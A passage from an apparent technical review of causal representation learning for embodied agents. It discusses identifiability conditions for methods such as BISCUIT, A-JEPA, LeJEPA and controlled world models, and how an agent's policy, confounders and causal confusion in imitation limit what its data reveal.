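The CausalWorld score is less impressive than it looks. Lippe and colleagues counted the cube's position, velocity and rotation as one variable because all three respond to the same touches. The other six variables were fingertip colours and friction values, which they displayed as colours and programmed to change on particular touches. The earlier methods also failed to reproduce the robot and cube in their pictures, so their low scores may reflect poor image encoding more than a weaker principle.

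In the kitchen, many interactions are either on or off, such as opening a microwave. The agent chose random valid actions, and the program received the image position of the object the agent acted on. This position nearly identifies the target, although the program still had to work out which variable was there. BISCUIT separated most of the variables but not the egg and the plate. Lippe and colleagues attribute this to a strong dependence between the two, since the objects cannot overlap and the agent can hold only one at a time.

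BISCUIT could also combine the encodings of two kitchen pictures into a scene with the stove on and the egg still raw. The simulator never produces this scene, because it cooks the egg as soon as the stove comes on. The network had therefore learned to represent the stove separately from its effect on the egg.

### Mechanism sparsity and few arrows

Another approach is to look for the coordinates with the simplest causal graph. Lachapelle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume that each action affects few variables, or that each variable depends on few others from the previous moment. Their program learns an encoding and a graph together, and training favours graphs with fewer arrows.

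Suppose the equations for the two blocks are

- next R = R + push + noise
- next B = B + 0.5R + noise

The graph has four arrows: from the push to R, from R to its own next value, from R to B, and from B to its own next value. In the rotated coordinates, P and Q both respond to the push, and the next value of each depends on the current values of both, so the graph has six arrows. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variance for both blocks, the two descriptions predict equally well, but the true one has fewer arrows. Unlike CITRIS, this method needs no flags, and unlike BISCUIT, it allows a variable to respond to an action in more than two ways.

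Some graphs do not provide enough information to separate every variable. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* shows that it is sufficient for each variable to affect its own next value and for no two variables to affect each other directly. The equations above meet this condition, but real blocks can push each other. When they do, the variables may still be separable if each action affects only a few of them.

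An extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), shows, for any given graph, which variables a program can separate and which may stay mixed. It also covers interventions on several variables at once with unknown targets. All its experiments use synthetic data.

The main difficulty for agents is that the theory uses one graph for all moments. In a typical scene, few objects touch at any moment, but almost any two could touch eventually, so the graph for a whole trajectory has many arrows even though each frame needs only a few. Mechanism sparsity is also difficult to train. When Lippe and colleagues tested it on the coloured tiles, where its assumptions mostly hold, it did not reliably recover the variables.

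### A-JEPA and sufficiently varied actions

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) study when a JEPA, which predicts the encoding of the next picture, must recover the causal variables. Their version, action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA), relies on the actions having sufficiently varied effects and does not assume on-off switches or a sparse graph.

They assume that d hidden variables produce the observations:

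- sᵢ at time t = fᵢ(its direct causes at t − 1, the action at t − 1, εᵢ)
- observation at time t = g(s₁, …, s_d at time t)

The noise terms εᵢ are independent of one another and of the previous state and action. Variables affect each other only from one frame to the next, so they are independent given the previous state and action. The observation map g must be smooth and invertible, so that each observation determines all the variables.

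The condition on actions uses the logarithm of each variable's transition probability,

qᵢ = log p(sᵢ | its previous causes, action).

For a given action, the slope and curvature of each qᵢ (its first and second derivatives with respect to sᵢ) give 2d numbers in total. Subtracting these from the corresponding numbers for each of 2d other actions gives a 2d × 2d matrix, which the theorem requires to be invertible. Each possible state therefore needs 2d + 1 suitable actions, or five for two variables and eleven for five variables.

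To see where this number comes from, suppose a rival encoding has coordinates z₁, …, z_d, and write each true variable as a function of them, sᵢ = Tᵢ(z). Changing coordinates multiplies the probability of an outcome by the same factor for every action, so this factor cancels when two actions are compared. The model treats the rival coordinates as independent given the past, so each contributes its own separate term to the log-probability. Differentiating with respect to two different coordinates, zⱼ and zₖ, must therefore give zero:

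Σᵢ [(change in slope of qᵢ) × ∂²Tᵢ/∂zⱼ∂zₖ + (change in curvature of qᵢ) × (∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ)(∂Tᵢ/∂zₖ)] = 0.

Each of the d variables contributes two unknowns, the second derivative and the product of first derivatives. Comparing 2d actions with the original one gives 2d equations for these 2d unknowns. If the matrix is invertible, the only solution is that all the unknowns are zero, so no true variable can depend on two rival coordinates. Together with a step showing that the encoding loses no information about the state, this establishes component-wise recovery.

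In the example, R = (P + Q)/√2 and B = (Q − P)/√2, so the second derivatives are zero and the products are ½ and −½. A Gaussian with variance σ² has curvature −1/σ². The hard push changes the curvature for R from −1 to −¼ and leaves the one for B unchanged, so the left side of the equation is ½ × ¾ = 0.375. Since this is not zero, P and Q are impossible, as expected. One change of variance was enough because the example considered only one rotation, whereas the theorem has to exclude every smooth mixture.

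For Gaussian noise, this condition requires the actions to change both the mean and the variance of every variable, in sufficiently different combinations. If the actions change only a variable's mean, its curvature stays the same and the matrix contains a row of zeros. Changing only the variance also fails, because the slope and curvature then change in a fixed ratio.

Training minimises

−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ),

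where z is the encoding and a the action. The first term rewards accurate prediction. H is the entropy, which measures how widely the encodings spread out, and including it stops the network from giving every picture the same encoding. The theorem states that an encoder that minimises this objective recovers each variable separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling, if λ is greater than 1.

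That last condition is a problem. The proof assumes that training reaches the objective's theoretical lower bound. The encodings lie between 0 and 1, and with λ above 1 they reach the bound only if they fill this range evenly and independently. Separate encodings of R and B cannot be independent if the block positions are correlated, as causes and effects usually are. Setting λ to 1 removes this requirement, and the other steps of the proof still work, so the basic result still holds.

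Entropy is hard to calculate, so in practice A-JEPA uses next encodings from other transitions as wrong answers. Let S(z) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to z as the next encoding. The practical loss is

αS(correct answer) + (1 − α) log[average of exp(−S(wrong answer)/τ)],

where α sets the balance between the terms and τ is a constant. On synthetic data, recovery was poor for α below 0.5 and best near 0.51. If the second term measured entropy exactly, α = 0.51 would correspond to λ = 0.96, slightly below the range in the theorem.

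### How well A-JEPA recovers the variables

The synthetic data came from equations that matched the theory, and each action setting stayed fixed for a whole episode. Half of the numbers describing an action changed the variables' averages, and the other half changed their variances. For five variables, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.857 with five action settings and 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires at least eleven settings, so the score was only about 0.1 lower when that condition failed. However, 0.857 is weak evidence of separation, because the completely mixed pair P and Q scores 0.71.

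Liu, Huang and Shi also broke the assumptions one at a time. The MCC fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as they removed more of the observed numbers. It also fell when actions changed only the averages or only the variances, as expected from the algebra. Replacing Gaussian noise with either of two other bell-shaped distributions made little difference, but uniform noise lowered the MCC more.

The causal graph was harder to recover than the variables. Even with an MCC near 0.96, the best F1 score for the arrows was about 0.70, mostly because the program missed real arrows. It also considered only graphs whose arrows follow a fixed order, apart from each variable's effect on itself, so it could not represent two blocks that push each other.

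Liu, Huang and Shi then compared A-JEPA with LeWM and another predictive model, PLDM, on images from four simulated control tasks. A-JEPA had the highest MCC on all four. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, a separate network could predict the state from PLDM's encoding with an R² of 0.989, yet PLDM's MCC was only 0.485. Its encoding contained nearly all the information about the state, but its individual coordinates did not match the state variables well. A-JEPA reached an MCC of 0.865 on this task in the run used to choose the size of its encoding.

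In the corresponding run on Push-T, the MCC was only 0.620. This may understate how well A-JEPA recovered the positions, because two of the seven quantities in the score were the pusher's movements up to the next frame, and the encoder received only one image at a time.

In a final experiment, Liu, Huang and Shi used RoboNet, a collection of real videos from several types of robot. They trained the models on three types and tested them on two others without further training. The table gives the R² of predictions 20 steps ahead.

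| Unseen robot | A-JEPA | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | 0.91 | 0.01 | −8.7 |
| Sawyer | 0.90 | 0.52 | −13.3 |

This is a large improvement in prediction on robots the model had never seen. But the score measures how well each model predicts its own encodings of later frames, not true positions or angles. An encoding that mostly described an unchanging background could be easy to predict. The experiment therefore shows that the learned dynamics transfer, but not that A-JEPA recovered causal variables from real video.

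### How ordinary tasks fit the assumptions

Many games allow only a few actions. A paddle that can move up, move down or stay still has three, which meets BISCUIT's minimum for at most three variables and A-JEPA's condition for one. A robot motor can produce countless forces, but these do not help A-JEPA if they change only how far a block moves on average. Treating several successive actions as one gives more combinations. For example, five choices among three moves give 243 combinations, and Liu, Huang and Shi group five actions between frames in their control tasks. However, grouping leaves more time for objects to affect each other between frames.

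All four methods assume that the variables at each step are independent given the past, and those effects violate this assumption. Suppose the red block hits the blue one between two frames, so that next B = 0.5 × next R + U. Random variation in the red block's movement then affects the blue block within the same step, so R and B are not independent given the past, but R and D = B − 0.5R are. A method that requires independence would therefore recover R and D, the alternative that perfect interventions ruled out in the image experiments, instead of the true variables R and B.

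Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) extended CITRIS to this case with iCITRIS. They point out that slow frame rates invalidate the earlier identifiability results. iCITRIS recovers variables that affect each other within a frame, but it again requires known intervention targets.

A faster camera does not solve the problem for A-JEPA. If frames are close enough together, a motor command directly affects only the gripper before the next frame. The blocks move later, in response to the gripper's position, so their transition probabilities are the same for every action and their rows in the matrix are zero. With longer gaps between frames, actions do affect the blocks, but through collisions that break the independence assumption. The lamp never responds to the gripper, so its rows are zero at any frame rate.

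CITRIS is better at handling variables that actions don't affect, such as the lamp, because it can place them in the leftover group. In a version of Pong, nobody intervened on the score, and CITRIS placed it in that group. Mechanism sparsity may work without actions if each variable depends only on its own past, but blocks that collide don't meet this condition.

Contacts also fit poorly with BISCUIT's assumption of two mechanisms, because a collision's effect varies with speed and direction. In CausalWorld, BISCUIT's learned switches matched the real collisions between robot and cube with an F1 score of only 0.50, partly because they often turned on a frame early. When the gripper is too far away to touch anything, no available action can turn on either block's switch, but the theorem requires distinct patterns in every state. The CausalWorld experiment partly avoided this problem by including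 the robot's joint angles in the action, along with its motor commands.

Hidden state is a problem for all of these methods because they assume that a single observation determines the variables, apart from any noise in the image. For their Pong experiment, Lippe and colleagues added the ball's velocity to each image as an extra channel. An agent can instead encode several frames together, but this doesn't help if the gripper hides a block in every frame.

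Finally, some actions move many things at once. If the robot carries both blocks on a tray, its actions change their positions together, and neither CITRIS's flags nor BISCUIT's switches can separate them. Dropping one block occasionally would help, but the data must include those drops, because the conditions apply only to actions the agent has taken.

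## How the agent's own behaviour limits what its data can show

An agent's policy determines its actions, and therefore which of these conditions its data can meet. People who build an image dataset can choose what goes into it. Brehmer and colleagues had a simulator intervene on every variable, and Gamella and colleagues set the lamp and the filters to whatever values a method required. An agent records only the situations its own behaviour produces, and training changes that behaviour. Early in training, an agent at the table bumps into both blocks from every side. Once it has learned to earn its reward by pushing the red block from the left, it does little else, so its new data contain little about the rest of the table.

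*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two world models for robot tasks. Both learned from the same 200 expert demonstrations, plus 1,000 episodes each from a learned policy. One model's episodes came from an early version of the policy, which still behaved in varied ways, while the other's came from the final version, whose behaviour was less varied. The first model predicted new data more accurately at every time span on both tasks. Both models used the same fixed image encoder, so the difference came from what they could learn from the episodes about the effects of actions.

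### Recovering the state up to a rotation

A narrow policy can also spoil the encoding. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a version of JEPA with two training goals. The first is to pull the encodings of neighbouring frames together. The second is to make the encodings as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so that they cannot all become the same.

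Suppose the true variables are independent standard Gaussians, and each changes from frame to frame as

next z = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where the noise is also standard Gaussian and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. If ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that stores z has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. A coordinate that stores the square of z (shifted and rescaled) has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one has 0.9³ = 0.73. Any coordinate is a mixture of such parts. One with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Every bit of curvature therefore makes neighbouring encodings less alike, and the best encoding is linear. Since its coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, it can differ from the true variables only by a rotation or reflection.

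This is weaker than component-wise recovery, because the rotated coordinates P and Q pass the test just as R and B do. But it rules out all the curved mixtures that make the general problem unsolvable, and it needs no labels, pairs or actions.

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear encoding. Although the Gaussian distribution prevents recovery from linear mixtures, it is the only one that makes recovery up to rotation possible in this setting.

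An agent's policy affects whether its states look Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues tested this on 64 by 64 pixel images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear function of the angles explained 95% of the variation in the encoding for ρ of 0.9 or more. With angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm to targets, a linear function never explained more than 50% of the variation, and the R² was negative for neighbouring frames.

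The policy had pushed the wrist towards two positions near its limits, and the arm hardly moved between neighbouring frames, so training the network to give those frames similar encodings taught it almost nothing. Pairing frames eight steps apart worked best. A linear function of the resulting encoding could predict the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78, so the encoding contained much of the information about them.

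The comparison changes several things at once. The shoulder could turn more than a half-circle, which the theory does not cover, and the two joints moved at different speeds. All encoders were also tested on the same Gaussian pictures, which included poses that the trained policy rarely reached. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the shape of the distribution alone, but it does show that the same arm and camera can give good or bad variables depending on what controls the arm. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions.

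### Two margins for a world with actions

LeJEPA ignores actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended the theory to a model that predicts the next encoding from the current one and the action. They assume that the state z changes according to

next z = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. The agent sees x = g(z), where g can be any invertible function. The state has a standard Gaussian distribution at every step, the states and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the noise is independent of both. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted encoding, again with the encodings forced to be standard Gaussian.

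Two quantities, both of which depend on the behaviour policy, determine whether this works. The first concerns how predictable the state is. Each direction in the state space has a predictable share, meaning the part of its variance that the previous state and action explain. Let λ_max be the largest such share and λ_min the smallest. The representation margin is

λ_min − λ_max².

The second is the conditional action variation, the variance in the actions once the state is fixed. The transition margin is the smallest such variance along any direction in action space.

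| Margin | What it secures if positive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The encoding is the true state, up to a rotation or reflection | One variable is so predictable that a curved function of it may beat another variable |
| Transition | The model is right about every action, including rare ones | Some combination of motor commands never varies independently of the state |

The proof first replaces the predictor with the best one for each encoding, which predicts the average next encoding given the current encoding and the action. The remaining error is the total variance, which is fixed, minus the predictable part, so minimising the error means finding the most predictable encoding.

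The next step applies the argument from LeJEPA with several different shares of predictable variance. At least a fraction λ_min of the variance in the linear part of an encoding is predictable, compared with at most λ_max² in any curved part. If λ_min > λ_max², replacing linear content with curved content always makes the encoding less predictable, so the best encoding is linear. The Gaussian requirement then restricts it to a rotation or reflection, z → Qz, and the best predictor becomes Q(Az + Ba).

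For example, if the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. The true state has a total predictable variance of 1.1, and an encoding that replaced the second variable with a curved function could reach at most 0.96. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.2, the true state reaches only 0.8, which is below 0.96, so the proof no longer rules out the curved encoding.

This condition is hard to meet in a scene filmed at a high frame rate. If the gripper's next position is 99% predictable, every other direction must be more than 98% predictable. A lamp whose flicker is only 50% predictable fails the condition, with a margin of about −0.48.

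So far the predictor is right only for the combinations of state and action that occur in the data. If the transition margin is positive, the Gaussian distribution covers every combination, although some may be very rare. A continuous predictor that is right on all the data is then right everywhere.

The rotation remains, however. In this model, actions shift the average of the next state but do not change its variance, so A-JEPA's stronger condition for separating individual variables is not met.

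### An error that the training data hide

A positive margin is enough with unlimited data and perfect training, but a small one leaves room for large errors. Take a gripper whose true rule is

next G = 0.8G + 0.5a + noise.

Suppose the policy always steers the gripper back towards zero by choosing a = −G plus exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Now consider a wrong model that predicts

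next G = 1.8G + 1.5a.

The two predictions differ by G + a, which is the exploration noise. On the policy's own data, the wrong model's squared error exceeds the true rule's by only 0.1² = 0.01 on average. But a planner must also evaluate actions the policy would not take.

| Gripper at G = 1 | True average | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's usual command, a = −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Planner's alternative, a = 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

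The wrong model makes the motor three times as strong as it is. If the exploration noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the average squared difference would be 1. A model with an excess error of 0.01 on the training data can therefore have an error of 1 on other actions, which is 100 times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the transition margin is m, then for any excess error δ on the training data there is a predictor whose error on the wider set of actions is δ/m. When the exploration noise has standard deviation σ, the margin is σ², so the error on the wider set is 1/σ² times as large as the excess error on the training data.

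Without exploration noise, a always equals −G, and both rules predict 0.3G. So does every other rule in which the number in front of G exceeds the number in front of a by 0.3. The data show how the gripper moves under this policy but not what the motor contributes, however much data the agent records.

The error on other actions concerns what happens if the agent takes a different action now, although Zhang and colleagues call it counterfactual. The two coin models made the same predictions for every question of this kind. Here the agent can find the answer by sending a different command.

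The theorem guarantees that a bad predictor exists, but not that training will find it. How likely training is to find it depends partly on the amount of data. In ordinary regression, the variance of the estimated effect of an action is s²/(nσ²), where n is the number of transitions, s² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the exploration noise. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the agent needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

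In an experiment in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), a world model of a simple four-room maze, trained on 150 expert trajectories, almost ignored the action and predicted whatever the expert usually did. The same model trained on 300,000 trajectories from the same source responded almost perfectly to every action. More data can thus make up for a narrow policy, provided that the policy sometimes departs from its usual actions.

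Zhang and colleagues tested both margins on states with two variables, observed through four curved maps, with 100,000 transitions per run. In the first test, they fixed one predictable share at 0.6 and raised the other from 0.1 to 0.6. The encoding and the predictions improved steadily, with no jump where the representation margin became positive. So although a positive margin is sufficient, networks can do reasonably well without one.

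In the second test, the exploration noise rose from 0 to 1 while the overall variance of the actions stayed fixed. With no noise, the model's predictions were accurate for the policy's own actions but badly wrong for others, and its estimates of A and B were unreliable. Both problems lessened as the noise increased. A planner that chose among 210 action sequences ended far from its goals with the poorly trained models and almost exactly on them with the best ones. The encoding was accurate throughout, so a network can represent the state well and still mispredict the effects of actions.

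These experiments follow the theory closely, and their observations were pairs of numbers instead of images. The theorem covers only linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and observations that reveal the whole state. If a gripper affects a block only on contact, the dynamics are not linear, and the actions have to vary enough near each block, where a policy may spend little of its time.

### Hidden causes of the action

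Varied actions are not enough if an unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and their outcomes, as the patients' ages did in the clinic example. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) calls such a factor a confounder.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it, while the camera that records the trip does not show the current. Suppose the boat's sideways movement in metres is

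movement = a + c,

where a is the rudder setting and c the current, with a variance of 1. The skipper sets a = −c + e, where e is random steering error with a variance of 0.25. The current and the correction cancel, so the recorded movement is just e. The covariance between rudder and movement is 0.25 and the variance of the rudder is 1.25, so a model trained on the log learns that one unit of rudder moves the boat 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 metres. In fact it moves the boat 1 metre.

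The rudder varies widely here, so the transition margin would look adequate. Recording more trips makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the noise is independent of the action. *Counterfactual World Models* notes that recorded data can reveal missing actions but cannot confirm that there is no hidden common cause.

An autopilot that steers from the same camera, with random exploration added, avoids the problem. Even the skipper's log would be usable if it recorded e separately. The covariance of e is 0.25 with both the movement and the rudder, and the ratio of the two covariances is 1, the true effect. Here e is an instrumental variable, meaning it is unrelated to the hidden causes and affects the outcome only through the action.

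An agent that learns from its own actions is less prone to confounding than one that learns from a human's, because its designers know what input its policy received. They can still create a confounder by accident. If the policy uses the last ten frames and the world model receives only one, anything in the other nine can influence both the action and what follows.

### Copying an expert for the wrong reason

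In imitation learning, a narrow policy can mislead an agent even when no causes are hidden from it. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

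Suppose a recording of 1,000 moments contains five stretches of braking, each 20 moments long, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first moment of each stretch and the first moment after it, so it makes ten errors and is 99% accurate. But a car that follows this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

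More information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite Wang and others (2019) as evidence from a realistic setting. Wang and others trained networks to drive in a video game with and without the car's past positions as input.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
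| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the recorded driving more accurately but drove worse. The usual check of measuring accuracy on held-out recordings does not detect this problem, because the expert made those recordings too.

To find the true causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that can act on any subset of the variables. They either ran it with different subsets and compared the total rewards, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the network's action depended on the subset. With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, so they estimated a score for each variable instead of testing every subset. On two simple control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to find the right variables.

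The method needs separate variables to choose from. When de Haan and colleagues randomly rotated the state of one task, mixing its variables as P and Q mix the two blocks, the reward after a fixed number of trials fell from −137 to −145. When the method asked an expert questions, the reward fell from −140 to −165. This is direct evidence, though from a small task, that the choice of coordinates can matter to an agent. For games with pictures, they used an autoencoder that encourages separate coordinates but is not guaranteed to find them. The method still removed most of the damage on all three games, but asking the expert did not help.

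Later researchers found the same problem elsewhere. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy for imitators that just repeat the previous action, and it needs no further interaction. Kaddour and colleagues describe a study in which robots learned a reward function from people's preferences between trajectories. The learned functions relied on the wrong features even when people had compared many trajectories.

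Large models also have this problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests three models that turn pictures and written instructions into robot movements. All three succeed in about 97 to 99% of trials on a standard benchmark. In one simulated task, every training episode began with two burgers, and the robot packed one burger and then the fries. When an episode began with a single burger, the models skipped it and went straight for the fries, because they had learned to pack the fries when one burger was on the table.

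The same models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. They completed these sequences in 40 to 75% of trials, but packed fries and then a drink in only 0 to 15%. The study also attributes the failures to small networks and low-resolution images, so the narrow demonstrations are probably only part of the cause.

### What it costs to widen the data

Random actions are the simplest remedy. They ensure that the agent's actions vary even in the same situation, and no hidden variable can influence them. But they reduce reward, and on a road or in a hospital they can be dangerous. If the reward lost at each step grows with the square of the exploration noise, reducing the noise does not reduce the total reward lost during learning. An agent with a tenth of the noise loses a hundredth as much reward per step but needs 100 times as many steps.

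Random motor commands produce few useful events. When a robot's gripper jitters in the air without touching any blocks, the data show how the motor moves the gripper but nothing about the blocks. One way around this is to use a simulator, where the agent can safely try unusual actions from any saved state. In *pico-WAM* (2026), supplementing demonstrations with simulated alternatives to the expert's actions improved a small world model's ranking of possible plans.

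An agent could instead learn which experiments are informative. In *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020), the agent meets many versions of a scene, with blocks that differ in mass, size and shape. If a block doesn't move when pushed, the cause could be its mass or the friction under it. Lifting the block removes friction with the ground, so the result depends on mass.

The agent learns to find such experiments through a reward. It applies one sequence of actions to every version of the scene and records the outcomes. The reward is high if the outcomes fall into two tight groups, because many causes acting together would usually spread them out. The agent then takes the blocks in one group, which have roughly the same mass, and looks for an experiment that divides them by another property.

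Without any task reward, the agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight and to roll objects to tell spheres from cubes. When Sontakke and colleagues retrained these behaviours for a task, the agents needed about 2.5 times less data than a planner that started from scratch. Policies that received the group labels also performed better with new masses and sizes.

The method finds properties that stay constant during an episode, and describes each only as high or low. It needs many versions of the scene that the agent can reset at will. The agents received positions from the simulator instead of pictures. Adding the curiosity reward to the task reward gave worse results than using one after the other, so learning about the world competed with earning the task reward.

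In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for intervening where its causal graph is uncertain. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit of uncertainty to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.08 bits. The graph can change with the situation. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked.

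Zhao and colleagues measured how accurately the model predicted unfamiliar states in simulated chemistry tasks. For one graph with two noisy variables, accuracy was 63% with a step that tests the graph's causal arrows by intervention and 48% without it. For a chain-shaped graph, the figures were 52% and 50%. Results varied widely between runs, so the benefit is clear only in some cases.

Their theorem also requires interventions that a robot usually cannot perform. For every arrow, some intervention must target exactly one of its two ends. Moving the gripper does this for the arrow G → R, but the arrow R → B requires an intervention on one of the blocks alone. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent already has the variables and can set them directly.

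*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) trained a program to choose interventions by comparing pairs of candidates. On a system of five known variables, the program's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method given the same number of experiments. This suggests that programs can learn to experiment well once the variables are available.

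People can also supply the missing variation. In work by de Haan and colleagues, an expert answers questions about unusual situations, but this takes the expert's time. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead changes the starting state of an episode. This removed misleading variables on two simple tasks without questioning the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) adds supervision from recordings of where a person looked while acting, which helps an imitator attend to the right objects.

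### The advantage of being able to act

Despite these limits, an agent may seem better placed to learn causes than a program that receives only photographs, because the agent can push the block and see what happens, while the program can't test anything. Lange (2025) points out in *Causality in the human niche* that the dynamics models of reinforcement learning already predict the results of interventions, even if their designers don't describe them in causal terms.

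The agent with the gripper can escape from the wrong rule by sending a few unusual commands, and randomising the rudder reveals an effect that can't be seen in the skipper's log. No amount of passive video offers the same guarantee. But the agent benefits only if it uses this ability, and ordinary rewards give it little reason to. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) contrasts the goal of causal learning, which is to find the true structure of the world, with the goal of reinforcement learning, which is to gain reward. Exploration means giving up some reward in the short run.

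In the most successful image experiments, the learning program received the results of interventions that someone else had chosen, whereas an agent has to choose its own experiments before it knows what the variables are. Causal curiosity partly avoids this problem by comparing whole trajectories, while the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Cooper and Velasquez start with a list of variables. None of the three methods has yet learned to choose its experiments from pixels.

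## Where the causal graph and the labels come from

Most agents that choose their own experiments have started from a list of variables that someone else supplied. Many methods also need a causal graph over those variables, or labels for what each action changed. The video a robot records of its own work doesn't come with these annotations, so someone has to supply them or the robot has to infer them.

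### What a graph does for an agent

Suppose the variables at the next step are independent of each other once the current state s and the action a are fixed. The transition then splits into one small mechanism for each of the d variables:

P(next s | s, a) = p(next s₁ | direct causes of s₁) × … × p(next s_d | direct causes of s_d).

The direct causes can include the action. To see how many numbers the graph saves, suppose the gripper, the lamp, the red block and the blue block can each take ten values, and consider a single motor command. Without the graph, a model needs a probability for every next state given every current state, which is 10,000 × 9,999 numbers (the last probability in each row follows from the others). With the graph, the gripper and the lamp each depend only on their own previous value, so they need 10 × 9 = 90 numbers each. The red block depends on itself and the gripper,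 and the blue block on itself and the red block, so they need 100 × 9 = 900 numbers each. The table also gives the counts for ten on-off variables with two direct causes each.

| Model | Table scene | Ten on-off variables |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | 99,990,000 | 1,047,552 |
| One mechanism per variable, using every variable | 360,000 | 10,240 |
| One mechanism per variable, using only direct causes | 1,980 | 40 |

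Adding a second motor command doubles the first two numbers for the table scene but raises the third by only 90, because the motor directly affects only the gripper.

Neural networks have a related problem, although they don't store such tables. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A network that predicts the state of door A from everything in the room may rely on the clock, and then fail at a time of day missing from its training data.

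The graph also shows which variables an agent can leave out. Wang, Xiao and colleagues keep the variables that the action affects, directly or through others, and the variables that influence those. On the table, the first group is G, R and B. A clamp that stops the blocks would belong to the second group, even though the gripper can't move it. The lamp belongs to neither, so the agent can plan without it unless the reward depends on it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a reward for opening a door only when the clock shows 1 pm.

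If the graph includes arrows into the reward, the agent can drop more variables. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes keeping only the direct causes of the reward and the variables that influence them through the dynamics.

### What each kind of annotation costs

Annotators can supply the values of the variables, the targets of interventions or the graph itself. All three take more work for trajectories than for still images. At four values per image, a thousand photographs of the table need 4,000 values, while an hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames and needs 432,000.

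A whole collection of photographs can share one causal graph and one label for the intervention target, because the person who moved the red block, for example, knows what they moved. In a trajectory, the target can change from one frame to the next, and contacts add and remove arrows in the graph. Four variables have 12 possible arrows between them, so labelling every frame would take about 1.3 million yes-or-no decisions.

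| Annotation | From a simulator | From a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Values of variables | All of them, from its stored state | Its own joint angles, but not the positions of the blocks |
| Intervention targets | Which variables an intervention changed | The motor command, but not what the gripper touched |
| Causal graph | Often a list of contacts at each step | No direct record |

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes using a simulator's contacts between objects as labels for the causal graph. For blocks that push each other, these contacts are close to the causal graph, but they would miss the effect of a magnet that pulls from a distance.

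People can label real recordings, but they may disagree about the right answer. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) compared their learned graphs with human judgements of which vehicles influence a car in real traffic. They call these labels subjective and treat them only as a qualitative reference. For simulated scenes, they also used the objects' true outlines, annotations that a camera does not supply.

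### Learning the graph when the variables are known

An agent that already has its variables can learn the graph from its own transitions. Causal dynamics learning (CDL), the method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, tests each possible arrow separately. To test the arrow from R to B, it checks whether the current R improves the prediction of the next B when the program already knows the action and every other current variable. The score is the average of

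log [p(next B | action, all variables) / p(next B | action, all variables except R)].

This is the conditional mutual information, and CDL draws an arrow if it exceeds a threshold.

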